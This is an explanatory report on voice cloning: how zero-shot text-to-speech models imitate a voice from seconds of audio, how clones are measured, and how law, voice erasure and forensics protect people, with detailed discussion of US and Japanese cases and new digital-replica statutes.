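# Protecting people from voice cloning through law, model-level erasure and forensic detection

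## How does voice cloning work, and where could it be stopped?

Voice cloning means generating speech that sounds like a particular real person. It usually relies on a text-to-speech (TTS) model, which turns written text into spoken audio, so the user can make the imitated voice say anything. Its welcome uses include giving a voice back to people who have lost theirs and reproducing a speaker's voice in a language they do not speak. It also lets people sell, advertise or deceive in someone else's voice.

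Law, model design and forensics can protect people at different points between the original recording and the listener. A legal right lets people object to the use of their voice. Voice erasure changes a text-to-speech model, or the way it runs, so that it no longer imitates a named person. Forensic methods help people and software recognise synthetic speech once it exists. How much each can do depends on how current models obtain a voice.

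### From hours of speech to a few seconds

Until about 2018, imitating someone's voice generally meant training a model on that person's speech. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual training set at dozens of hours of speech from one speaker, or hundreds of hours from many, and the best results required clean studio recordings. Systems with many voices kept a fixed table with one entry per speaker. They usually needed tens of minutes of training speech for each speaker, according to *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). To imitate anyone else, someone had to collect and transcribe recordings of that person and train the model further, and the work this took incidentally protected most people.

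Zero-shot cloning removes the labour. The model imitates a voice from a short recording, called the reference clip, without any training on that person.

Jia and colleagues at Google built an early voice cloning system that used speaker embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from audio that represent how a person sounds. They first trained a separate network, the speaker encoder, on 36 million short utterances from 18,000 people. It learned to tell whether two utterances came from the same speaker, so training moved the embeddings of one person's utterances closer together and those of different people further apart. They then trained a text-to-speech model on texts paired with the embedding of the person reading each one. To clone a voice, the operator gives the encoder a few seconds of anyone's speech. The encoder converts the speech into an embedding of 256 numbers, and the text-to-speech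 model reads new text in a voice based on that embedding.

A model can clone a speaker who is absent from its training data because training produces a general space of voices, in which any speaker has a position. When Jia and colleagues picked positions at random, the model produced voices unlike any it had trained on. Early clones of new people were rough, however. On a five-point scale of similarity to the real speaker, raters gave 4.22 to clones of people in one training set and 3.28 to clones of people outside it. The method also needed thousands of training speakers to work.

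VALL-E, a model built by Wang and colleagues at Microsoft, needs no speaker encoder. A codec (a program that compresses audio) turns each second of sound into 75 frames of eight codes, so a three-second clip becomes 1,800 codes. Given a text and the codes so far, VALL-E predicts the codes that come next, much as a language model predicts words. To clone a voice, the operator supplies the codes of a reference clip as the sound so far and puts the clip's transcript before the new text. The most probable continuation of a recording is more speech by the same person, so the model generates the new speech in that voice. It also tends to keep the room's echo and the emotion of the clip. Researchers call this ability in-context learning, and Wang and colleagues attributed it to scale. They trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of speech from more than 7,000 people, about a hundred times as much as was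 used for the larger of the earlier systems.

A single model can now offer both the in-context and embedding routes, as Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS does (*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, Qwen Team, 2026). *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the same reference clips. With clean read speech, the in-context route came closer to the timbre of the voice (80.2 against 61.5 on a scale to 100), while the embedding route reproduced the speaker's timing better. The in-context route was also more fragile, since one wrong word in a very short transcript often made the model stall or invent speech. When a model offers both routes, a safeguard that works only by altering the embedding passed to the TTS model leaves the in-context route open.

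### Measuring a clone

Research on cloning, and on preventing it, relies heavily on two measures. Speaker similarity (SIM) is the cosine similarity of two speaker embeddings: multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths multiplied together. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a real recording gives (2, 1, 2), a clone of the same person gives (3, 0, 0), and a stranger's recording gives (−2, 1, 2). Each list has length 3, since for the first √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and likewise for the others. Then:

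- real recording and clone: (2×3 + 1×0 + 2×0) / (3×3) = 6/9 ≈ 0.67
- real recording and stranger: (2×(−2) + 1×1 + 2×2) / (3×3) = 1/9 ≈ 0.11

These invented values are close to measured ones. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, compared 100 pairs of real recordings by the same speaker and found a mean SIM of 0.66, with the middle half of the pairs between 0.57 and 0.76. Pairs of different speakers averaged 0.09. Clones that their model made from three-second clips of people outside its training data averaged 0.649. By this measure, a clone resembles the person about as closely as another real recording does.

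SIM values from different embedding models are not comparable, because the scale depends on the model. The embedding model used in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) gave clones about 0.9 against their own reference clips and an average of 0.68 against other people. In the work of Kim and colleagues, a SIM of 0.68 would indicate a very good clone.

The second measure, word error rate (WER), shows how intelligible the speech is. A speech recogniser transcribes the generated audio, and the WER is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the intended text. If the text is "The train to Leeds leaves at ten from platform four" and the transcript has "needs" in place of "Leeds", the WER is one in ten, or 10%. The clones made by Kim and colleagues scored 2.1%, compared with 2.2% for real recordings. WER does not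 measure whose voice it is, but tests of voice erasure need it because a model that produced only noise for a protected person would do well on SIM, where a low score is the goal, and only the WER would show that the speech was unintelligible.

Neither number can replace the judgment of human listeners. In Baroudi and colleagues' tests on recordings of meetings, the model F5-TTS got the highest automatic score for speaker likeness of any system, but listeners mistook its clones for the real recording in only 1% of rounds.

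Removing a person's recordings from the training data barely protects them from cloning, as measured by SIM. Kim and colleagues trained a model from scratch without any speech from ten speakers. Its clones of those speakers scored 0.687, compared with 0.708 for the model that had trained on their speech.

### What a cloner needs in late 2026

The Qwen Team advertises that Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from as little as three seconds of audio. It trained the model on more than 5 million hours of speech in ten languages. The sample code for Zyphra's *ZONOS3-Mini* calls for a clip of five to ten seconds. Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* that Google's Gemini 3.8 TTS, which runs only as a hosted service, takes 30 seconds of audio and clones the voice after a consent check.

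The clip can be of poor quality. The technical report *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) describes a test of a newer Qwen model on real-world clips with background noise, echo or unclear speech. The model's SIM stayed between 0.74 and 0.77, while Qwen3-TTS, about six months older, scored 0.63 to 0.71 on the same clips. A voicemail greeting or a video from a noisy party may therefore be enough to clone a voice, and may work better with each generation of models.

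Several capable systems are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Qwen3-TTS and ZONOS3-Mini both carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and ZONOS3-Mini covers 43 languages. According to Bartlett (2026), in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, the weights of the smaller Qwen3-TTS take up 2.5 GB and fit easily on a home graphics card. Fish Audio's Drama 3, a much larger speech model from October 2026, covers 83 languages but needs 37 GB of graphics memory. F5-TTS, Chatterbox and XTTS-v2 are older and still in use. The hobby project *tts-bench* lists 99 open-source TTS models, not all of which can clone voices. Some developers have become more cautious. Bartlett notes that Mistral put the weights of every earlier Voxtral online, but not those of Voxtral 3. Withholding new weights does not remove the copies of older models that people already have.

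Good voice cloning does not require a large model. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (Guan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares about twenty systems on the same tests. On 1,088 English utterances, Qwen3-TTS had a speaker similarity (SIM) of 0.714 and a word error rate (WER) of 1.66%. ZipVoice, with roughly 0.1 billion parameters, had a SIM of 0.697 and a WER of 1.70%, close to the 0.709 and 1.84% of MOSS-TTS, which has 8 billion. Smaller models are sometimes worse, and the miniature version of MOSS-TTS had a SIM of only 0.499. Even so, limiting access to large computers would not stop ordinary people from cloning voices.

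### From recording to listener

*Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a harmless use of voice cloning that shows the whole process. Ronacher, a programmer looking for a narrator for a home-made computer game, cut 28 seconds from a video of their own conference talk, transcribed it with speech recognition, and used the clip to try out cloning with Qwen3-TTS. None of these steps required the voice to be Ronacher's own, and anyone who has spoken at a filmed event has left the same material in public.

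The path has five stages, and different people control them.

| Stage | What happens | Who can intervene | Remedies that act here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Someone obtains a few seconds of the voice | The speaker; whoever publishes or holds the recording | Contracts over recordings; protective noise, a faint disturbance that makes cloning from the recording fail |
| Model | A TTS model takes in the clip and a text | The developer; the hosting service; with open weights, the user | Consent checks, refusals and voice erasure; legal duties for tool makers |
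| Output | The model produces new audio | Whoever runs the model | A watermark, an inaudible signal that software can later recognise; legal limits on making replicas |
| Distribution | An advertisement, a post, a product or a phone call carries the audio | Platforms, sellers, phone companies | Legal demands for removal; automatic detection |
| Listener | Someone hears it and acts on it | The listener; later, an investigator or a court | Warnings during calls; forensic analysis; lawsuits |

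The law appears in every row, but it is mostly applied after someone has discovered the clone, starting from the later rows and working back to the earlier ones. Two legal terms are useful from the start. The right of publicity is a right to control the commercial use of one's identity, and it exists mostly under US state law. Newer statutes use the term "digital replica" for a realistic computer-made imitation of a person's voice or appearance.

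At the model stage, the available safeguards depend largely on where the model runs. A hosted service receives every reference clip, so it can refuse any of them, and it can watermark everything it generates. A user who has downloaded the weights controls both the model and its output. Lertpetchpun and colleagues point out that such a user can bypass any filter in front of the model, so they, like Kim and colleagues, try to change the weights instead.

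Fast generation also limits where cloning can be stopped. Qwen3-TTS can start producing audio about a tenth of a second after receiving text. In a live call, the last three stages happen almost at once, leaving no time for a platform to review the audio or a victim to demand its removal.

### Four cases

Four cases differ in where along this path a remedy has its best chance.

A voice actor discovers that a company is selling a synthetic voice that sounds like the actor's, perhaps under an invented name. The cloner can use more than a short clip because long, clean studio recordings exist, often held by former clients. Customers already know the voice is synthetic, so detecting that it is synthetic adds nothing. The hard part for the actor is showing whose voice it is and establishing a right in it. However, the actor can identify and locate the seller, and the product stays on sale long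 enough for a lawsuit.

In the second case, an advertisement imitates a celebrity who never endorsed the product. Protective noise comes too late for someone with decades of recordings already in circulation. But the advertiser usually has to buy space from a platform, which can check the advertisements it runs. Celebrities are also few enough that a hosted voice-cloning service can keep a list of those it will not imitate.

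The third victim is an ordinary person whose voice someone clones to phone a relative and ask for money. The speaker loses control of their voice, and the relative loses any money they send. A list of famous names won't include the speaker, and a list that covered every possible victim would have to include everyone. The caller is anonymous and may be running a downloaded model. The relative can judge the call only by its sound. In tests by Baroudi and colleagues, listeners who could replay the genuine recording next to a Qwen3-TTS clone still chose the clone as real in 27% to 36% of rounds.

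Finally, a fake clip of a politician saying something damaging spreads through thousands of accounts. Removing one copy achieves little, and platforms cannot simply delete every imitation they find because some are satire. The clip also may not come from a text-to-speech (TTS) model. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes how one extra layer and fairly brief further training enabled a model that generates video with sound to clone a voice from a short recording. On 674 pairs of speakers and texts, the model scored higher on speaker similarity than five dedicated voice-cloning systems. Erasing the politician's voice from every TTS model would not stop models like this one from cloning it.

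## Does a person have a legal right in the sound of their voice?

In the United States, a person can often stop a business from using an imitation of their voice commercially, but the right is narrow and comes mostly from state law. Federal copyright law protects a recording but does not stop anyone from imitating the voice in it. Federal trademark law protects a voice only when it works like a brand. The right of publicity, which comes from state law, does cover imitation, and judges have allowed lawsuits over AI voices to proceed under New York and California law.

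### Copyright covers the recording

Copyright protects a work that someone has fixed in a lasting form, such as a script or a recording. A voice is not such a work, because it can produce any number of performances and a recording captures at most a few of them.

Under section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act, the owner of a sound recording controls copies of its actual sounds, as well as remixes and rearrangements of them. The owner has no claim over a separate recording of other sounds, even if those sounds "imitate or simulate" the original. A tribute band can therefore release a note-perfect imitation of a record without the record company's permission, though it still needs a licence for the song.

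The same rule applies to a cloned voice. The model generates new audio, usually with new words, so its output rarely contains any of the sounds in the reference clip. A developer may have copied recordings to train the model, but that copying raises a separate legal question.

### Two singers and two advertisements

In the mid-1980s Ford's advertising agency asked the singer Bette Midler to perform "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial, but she declined. The agency, which had a licence for the song, hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. The commercial didn't use Midler's name or picture, but people who knew her singing thought the voice was hers.

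A lower court rejected Midler's claim, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived it in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). The judges held that a seller who deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product commits a wrong under California's common law, the law that judges develop case by case. Copyright law did not bar the claim, because a voice is "more personal than any work of authorship". In a ruling that still matters, the court rejected Midler's claim under section 3344 of California's Civil Code, which forbids the unauthorised use of a person's voice in advertising. It read the section as covering only the person's own voice, and the voice in the commercial was the backing singer's. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

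Tom Waits, a singer with a rasping voice, refused on principle to make commercials. In 1988 the snack company Frito-Lay ran a radio advertisement for tortilla chips with a jingle modelled on his song "Step Right Up", sung by a performer who had imitated him for years. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) the Ninth Circuit upheld $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages, which juries award to punish deliberate wrongdoing. The compensation included $100,000 for the market value of a Waits performance, although he had never wanted to sell one, and $200,000 for injury to his feelings. The court struck out a further $100,000 for false endorsement because it would have compensated him twice for the same harm.

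These decisions are more useful to a celebrity whose voice appears in a fake advertisement than to a working voice actor whose name the public does not know.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

Two such actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the text-to-speech company Lovo in New York in 2024. On 10 July 2025, in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, the federal judge J. Paul Oetken ruled on which of their claims could go forward (Oetken, 2025). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true, so he settled points of law and left the facts to be decided later.

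The actors allege that Lovo approached them through anonymous accounts on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. In 2019 someone they later identified as a Lovo co-founder paid Sage $400 to read test scripts that nobody outside the company would hear. In 2020 a Lovo employee paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings, promising to use them for "research purposes only". In 2023 the actors played an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* and heard what seemed to be Lehrman narrating. The voice came from Lovo, which was selling it to subscribers under the name Kyle Snow, apparently as the default voice of its software. Lovo was also selling a clone of Sage's voice as Sally Coleman. It told the actors' lawyers that it had permission, that sales were negligible and that it had removed both voices. The actors say the voices stayed on sale.

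The trademark claims failed because the actors sell the sound of their voices. The Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute, protects names, symbols and other marks that identify where a product comes from. Oetken accepted that a voice can be such a mark and that its owner need not be a celebrity. But clients hire Lehrman and Sage for their tone and delivery, so their voices are the product itself rather than a mark of its source. The judge compared the claims to a case in which the daughters of the baseball player Babe Ruth could not stop a publisher from putting his photograph in a calendar. The photograph was part of the calendar's content and did not indicate who had published it. A separate false advertising claim failed partly because Lovo had openly marketed the voices as clones.

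The copyright claim over the clones failed under Section 114(b). Lovo's software mimicked the actors' pitch, timbre and cadence in new recordings, and Oetken held that mimicry is not copying, however advanced the technology. Sage could still sue over a piece of her actual recording, which Lovo had played to investors and posted online. Copyright in a voice actor's work often belongs to the client, but Fiverr's terms gave buyers of voice-overs only limited rights unless they paid extra, which Lovo had not done. The actors also argued that Lovo infringed their copyright by training its model on the recordings. Oetken dismissed this claim because they had not explained in their complaint what training was, but he allowed them to try again.

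The claim under sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law fitted the complaint best. Section 50 prohibits the use of a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and section 51 lets the person sue. Lovo argued that the living had no protection against digital replicas because the legislature had mentioned replicas only in a later provision about dead people. Oetken disagreed because New York's highest court had ruled in 2018, before that provision existed, that a computer-generated image could count as a person's portrait, so the legislature had no need to add replicas of the living. Giving the voices invented names did not protect Lovo either, since listeners could still recognise the people behind them.

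Lovo also argued that the actors had sued too late. New York allows one year from first publication to sue, and Lovo had promoted the voices for more than a year. But a new publication starts a new one-year period, and a clone keeps producing new recordings. Oetken found it plausible that this exception applied. If other judges agree, a company that keeps an unauthorised voice on sale will remain open to lawsuits for as long as customers use it.

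Claims under consumer law and contract also survived. Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights in everything they made. That promise was misleading if, as Oetken thought possible, subscribers who used the voices could be liable under section 50. Lehrman and Sage could sue over it as competitors who had lost work. The Fiverr messages could amount to binding contracts even though Lovo's representatives had used screen names. A contract claim does not require anyone to recognise the voice, so it is useful to a little-known actor. But a contract binds only the company that made the promise, and gives no protection against a stranger who takes a clip from the internet.

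The actors then rewrote the training claim, and Lovo attacked the new version as speculative in its *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The parties were preparing evidence on a timetable that ran to August 2026, according to *Judge Oetken grants extension to discovery in Lerhman v. Lovo* (2026), on the litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. But Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells off a company's assets, and Oetken paused the case on 28 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). Lehrman and Sage had hoped to represent every voice actor whom Lovo had cloned without permission, but Lovo put its assets at $245,224, less than Waits alone received in compensation for one radio campaign.

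### Greene v. Google

Lovo admitted that it had made its voices from the actors' recordings. Google has made no such admission in its dispute with David Greene, a former National Public Radio host, over NotebookLM, which turns a user's documents into a podcast with artificial hosts. In *Greene v. Google*, filed in a California state court on 23 January, Greene (2026) accuses the company of "deliberate acts of theft". He alleges that the default male host has his sound, tone, cadence and mannerisms, and that he learned of the likeness from journalists and users. Vondran (2026) reports in *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court* that Google says it hired a professional actor and based the voice on that person.

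Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene was really complaining about copied broadcasts, which would make it a copyright dispute. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed and sent it back to state court on 23 July 2026 (*Greene v. Google LLC*). He distinguished the material used to train an AI system from the system's output. Copyright law governs the copying of broadcasts for training, but Greene's four claims all concern the output, a voice that allegedly imitates his. Since copyright does not cover a voice, it did not displace those claims. Google also argued that *Midler* was different because a human did the imitating in that case, but Breyer answered that the *Midler* ruling rested on imitation in general.

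Breyer contrasted Greene's case with *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), in which a singer objected to the use of a sample from one of her songs. Copyright law displaced the publicity claim in *Laws* because the defendant had used only a piece of a recording. Oddly, this distinction means a person may have a better publicity claim against a company that imitates them than against one that reuses their actual performance.

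Breyer decided only which court should hear the case, not whether Google used Greene's recordings, whether the host imitates him or whether Google owes him anything. Google then tried to end the case in state court with a demurrer, arguing that the complaint fails even if every fact alleged in it is true. Coats (2026) reported in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* on 29 October that a California judge had overruled the demurrer. Greene now has to prove the facts he alleged.

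### A ruling in Tokyo

The defence that a voice merely sounds like someone's has also failed in Japan. Kenjiro Tsuda, an anime actor famous for his baritone, sued over a TikTok account whose anonymous operator had used an AI voice to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends and the paranormal. The account had over 200,000 subscribers, and viewers often commented that the voice sounded like Tsuda's. The defendant argued that it resembled Tsuda's voice but was not his.

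*Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court recognised a right to one's voice for the first time in Japan. Presiding Judge Aya Takahashi compared a voice to a portrait, since both stand for an individual. She held that unauthorised use infringes publicity rights where the user obviously intends to exploit the voice's commercial appeal. Her reasoning is close to that in *Midler* because both focus on trading on a known voice, regardless of who or what produced the sounds.

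The court accepted the principle Tsuda argued for, which will help other Japanese actors more than it helped him. It dismissed his lawsuit because the videos were already gone from the platform and its servers, as Amber V (2026) explains in *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed*.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Surviving an early motion is much easier than winning. Vondran, a lawyer who follows the *Greene* case, expects that Greene will have to prove that listeners identify the voice with him, that Google used it knowingly and for a commercial purpose, and that he suffered a loss.

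**Identifiability.** Lehrman and Sage filed statements from people in their industry who recognised the clones. They could also quote Lovo's own marketing, which called its synthetic voices "practically indistinguishable" from real ones. Greene has the journalists and users who contacted him. Such witnesses came forward because they noticed a likeness, so they cannot show how many listeners noticed nothing. A survey of people who did not know what the dispute was about would be better evidence. Google can be expected to reply that a relaxed pace and conversational pauses belong to public radio in general. A high speaker similarity score would not settle the matter either, because it can show that two voices are alike but not that one came from the other. (Whether courts can rely on forensic comparison of voices is a question in its own right.)

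This test requires fame in some places. The *Midler* rule protects only widely known voices, so it excludes most people. Section 50 of the New York law, however, protects "any living person", and the plaintiff only has to be recognisable.

Google's statement that it hired an actor does not settle whether it knowingly used Greene's voice. Ford and Frito-Lay also hired performers, and they lost because those performers deliberately imitated someone. The useful evidence would be Google's instructions to the actor, its reasons for choosing that person, the recordings in its training data and any internal remarks about whom the voice resembled. Greene's case would closely resemble *Midler* if the actor had Greene's broadcasts to copy, but it would be weak if the actor simply spoke naturally.

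The statutory publicity claim, under section 3344, requires knowing use and, as the Ninth Circuit read it in 1988, use of the plaintiff's own voice. The common-law claim covers imitation, so if Google proves that the voice belongs to its actor, it may defeat the statutory claim and still face the common-law one. In New York, knowledge is not one of the four elements that Oetken listed, which are use of the voice, within the state, for advertising or trade, and without written consent.

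**Commercial purpose.** The actors had little trouble with this element because Lovo sold the voices themselves and used them in promotional videos. New York courts define a trade purpose broadly, as a use that attracts customers to a business, but exclude newsworthy uses and matters of public interest. The question is harder for NotebookLM, whose host is a feature inside a product. Google can argue that nobody hears the host as an advertisement or as Greene's endorsement.

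A proposed class action against the music generator Suno in federal court in Massachusetts poses a similar problem. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* describes the claim by Isbell, a Grammy-winning musician, and several others that users can type in an artist's name and receive songs, descriptions and cover art that evoke the artist. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that the claim rests on the publicity laws of more than a dozen states, and that a judge let it continue in November 2026. If the musicians win, a company could be liable for offering someone's identity as part of its product, even if it doesn't use that identity in an advertisement.

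To set damages, a court can estimate what a licence for the voice would have cost, what work the plaintiff lost or what profit the defendant made. Each amount is hard to estimate when the voice is one of a product's many features. People use NotebookLM mainly because it summarises their documents, and Google can argue that another pleasant voice would have earned it as much. *Waits* shows that damages for injured feelings can exceed the market price of the voice, but that verdict followed a deliberate imitation of an artist known for refusing such work. The voice of someone with no performing career may have almost no market value. Section 3344 sets a minimum award of $750, far less than a contested lawsuit costs.

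### When the likeness is an accident

As companies create more synthetic voices, some will resemble living people whom the developers have never heard of. Oetken considered a similar case with human voices, in which a newcomer to voice acting happens to sound very like Lehrman or Sage. Trademark law does not require intent, so if it protected voices as such, established actors could sue the newcomer just for working as a voice actor. Oetken gave this as a reason to keep trademark law narrow. A publicity rule limited to deliberate imitation avoids this problem because it does not cover accidental resemblance.

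A company may, however, learn of a likeness only after it has released a voice. Suppose it hired a consenting actor in good faith and then heard from someone who sounds the same. If continued use then counted as a knowing wrong, that person could veto the use of the actor's natural voice. A complaint can have a similar effect without a court ruling. In 2024 OpenAI stopped offering one of its ChatGPT voices after the actor Scarlett Johansson called it "eerily similar" to her own, although the company said that another actor had recorded it. It would be fairer to base liability on how the company made the voice. A company would be liable if it chose the actor for the resemblance or coached the actor towards it, but not otherwise, even if it kept using the voice after a complaint.

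The balance is different for a voice that belongs to nobody, such as those Jia and colleagues generated at random. No actor's livelihood depends on such a voice, and replacing it costs little, so it would be reasonable to expect a company to change it once someone shows that listeners mistake it for that person's voice.

Either approach depends on records. A developer that keeps its casting instructions, consent forms and lists of training recordings can use them to rebut a mistaken accusation, but the same records would also show if it had imitated a voice deliberately.

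### Suits over training data and voiceprints

A publicity claim requires an imitation, but some speakers object to a company's earlier use of their recordings to build a system. Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta, alleging that the companies used their voices to develop AI or other voice technology. In late July 2026, both companies asked federal judges to dismiss the cases, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

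Claims of this kind need a legal basis that does not depend on the output. Speakers who own their recordings can try copyright, but a developer can answer that training is fair use, an exception that allows certain uses without permission. A California judge accepted that defence in June 2025 for books that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. Oetken noted that decision in the Lovo case and left open whether the defence would work for voices.

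Biometric privacy law can also protect a person's voice. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to obtain written consent before it collects a person's voiceprint. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The law has a large advantage for people who could never meet the *Midler* test, because the speaker need not be famous or show that anyone cloned the voice or that they lost money.

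How far a voiceprint law protects people from cloning depends largely on what counts as a voiceprint. An ordinary recording of someone reading a novel may not qualify. A speaker embedding is more likely to, because it distinguishes one person from another. But VALL-E and similar models don't need a speaker embedding, so such a law might cover one method of cloning and miss another that does the same harm.

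## What do the new digital-replica laws add?

Most older American law on voices protects people who are famous or can show that someone used their voice to sell something. Since 2024, Tennessee, California and New York have passed statutes that expressly cover simulated voices or digital replicas, each closing a particular gap. Congress has been considering a much broader bill, the NO FAKES Act, which would give every individual a federal right over replicas of their voice and press websites to take down unauthorised ones. The main European rules now in force instead require labels on synthetic speech and let people have their personal data deleted.

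### Tennessee

The *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (Tennessee General Assembly, 2024), or ELVIS Act, took effect on 1 July 2024. It gives every individual, famous or not, a property right in their voice. The act defines a "voice" as any sound readily identifiable as a particular person's, whether it contains "the actual voice or a simulation". Bette Midler's statutory claim failed because the voice belonged to another singer, but that argument would fail under Tennessee's definition.

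The Act forbids knowingly using a person's voice in advertising, sales or fundraising without consent. It also forbids publishing, performing or distributing a voice while knowing that the person has not authorised it, so a fake clip of a politician could break the law even if it isn't used to sell anything. These provisions are not limited to computer-generated voices, and *Suspicious Minds* (Dickinson Wright) warns that they may reach human imitators such as cover bands.

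The Act also makes people liable for distributing software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce "a particular, identifiable individual's" voice, if they know that the individual has not agreed. A model trained to sing like one star fits that description, but Qwen3-TTS fits it poorly because it imitates whoever is in the reference clip. A plaintiff could argue that a cloning tool produces a particular person's voice every time someone uses it, but that reading would make the word "particular" redundant.

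Victims can sue for money and a court order to stop the use. Violating the ELVIS Act is a misdemeanour that carries up to 11 months and 29 days in jail, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf, so the singer need not pay for the lawsuit. The right lasts for ten years after the singer's death, then continues until the heirs go two years without using it commercially. Keeping a recording on sale counts as use. Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act* concludes that some of these rights may last forever.

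The exemptions cover news, commentary, satire, parody, fleeting uses and portrayals of a person as themselves, unless the portrayal is meant to pass as an authentic recording and does so. But they apply only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment", the constitutional guarantee of free speech, so a satirist may have to win a constitutional argument to qualify. Broadcasters and publishers used to be liable for an unlawful advertisement only if they knew about it. They are now also liable if they reasonably should have known.

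### California

California passed two laws in 2024, one about contracts and one about the dead.

The first, AB 2602, is now *Labor Code section 927* (California Legislature). Suppose that an actor records dialogue for a video game and signs a contract that lets the studio use a simulated version of the actor's voice however it likes. The studio cannot enforce that clause against the actor if three conditions all hold:

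- the replica would do work that the actor would otherwise have done in person;
- the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and those uses depart from the terms of the job or the basic character of the recording;
- the actor had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica licence, with its commercial terms clearly set out in a signed document, nor a union agreement that deals with replicas.

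A vague clause therefore remains enforceable if the actor's lawyer negotiated it, and a specific one remains enforceable even if the actor had no advice. The section keeps people from unknowingly signing away their voices, but not from accepting bad terms. When a clause is unenforceable, the studio can no longer claim the actor consented, but the actor must still sue under another law to recover damages.

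New York has a similar contract law. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it covers only contracts made or changed on or after 1 January 2025, while California's rule covers new replica performances from that date even under older contracts. The New York law therefore doesn't help a voice actor who signed a broad release there in 2015.

The other California law protects "deceased personalities", people whose voice or other identifying features had commercial value when they died or because they died. The state already restricted the use of their voices on merchandise and in advertising. *California AB 1836* (AGORA, 2024) adds a ban on producing or distributing a digital replica of such a person in a film, song or other expressive work without the consent of whoever holds the rights. The minimum award is $10,000, compared with $750 for merchandise, and protection lasts 70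 years after death. News, criticism, satire, parody, documentary portrayals and fleeting uses are exempt.

The New York State Bar Association illustrates the change with a 2024 track on which the rapper Drake used an AI imitation of Tupac Shakur's voice. The older provision would probably not have applied, because Drake was not using the voice to market a product, but the new one requires no commercial purpose.

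It does not require knowledge either. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, asked legislators to limit liability to people who knew that the rights holder had not consented, but the enacted provision contains no such limit. As worded, it could make a company owe $10,000 for distributing a song that the company did not know contained a replica. Defendants could argue that liability is still confined to uses on products or in advertising, because a later sentence in the same section contains that limit and the legislature did not change it when it added films and songs. A court would probably avoid a reading that made the new ban pointless.

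Neither statute gives living Californians a similar right over replicas in songs and films. They still depend on the older publicity law, so living singers have less protection against these replicas than dead singers do.

### New York

New York's replica statute, Section 50-f of the Civil Rights Law, also concerns the dead. Since May 2021 it has protected performers who lived in the state when they died and who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument, according to the law firm MSK. Their heirs can sue over unauthorised uses.

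New York expanded liability for digital replicas through amendments that took effect on 11 December 2025. The amendments broadened the definition of a digital replica, which had covered only newly created, original, computer-generated material, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026). Commercial use of a dead person's vocal replica now requires consent from their heirs or executors, according to Mondaq. Section 50-f has exceptions for satire, criticism and newsworthy works.

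Living New Yorkers rely on the older sections 50 and 51, which Judge Oetken applied to cloned voices in the Lovo case. A separate law, in force since 9 June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers". The law firm Golenbock notes that the penalties fall on the business that made the advertisement, not on the channel that ran it. This law covers invented people, so it does not help a real person whose voice someone has copied.

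### The NO FAKES Act

The federal bill would apply to the living and the dead in every state. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the current version in May 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended text by voice vote on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). On 30 September the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Her fellow Republican Ted Cruz blocked it, although he had voted for it in committee, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Bryan Lourd, head of the talent agency CAA, was still calling on Congress to pass the bill on 21 November, according to Galindo (2026), in *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*. If Congress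 does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

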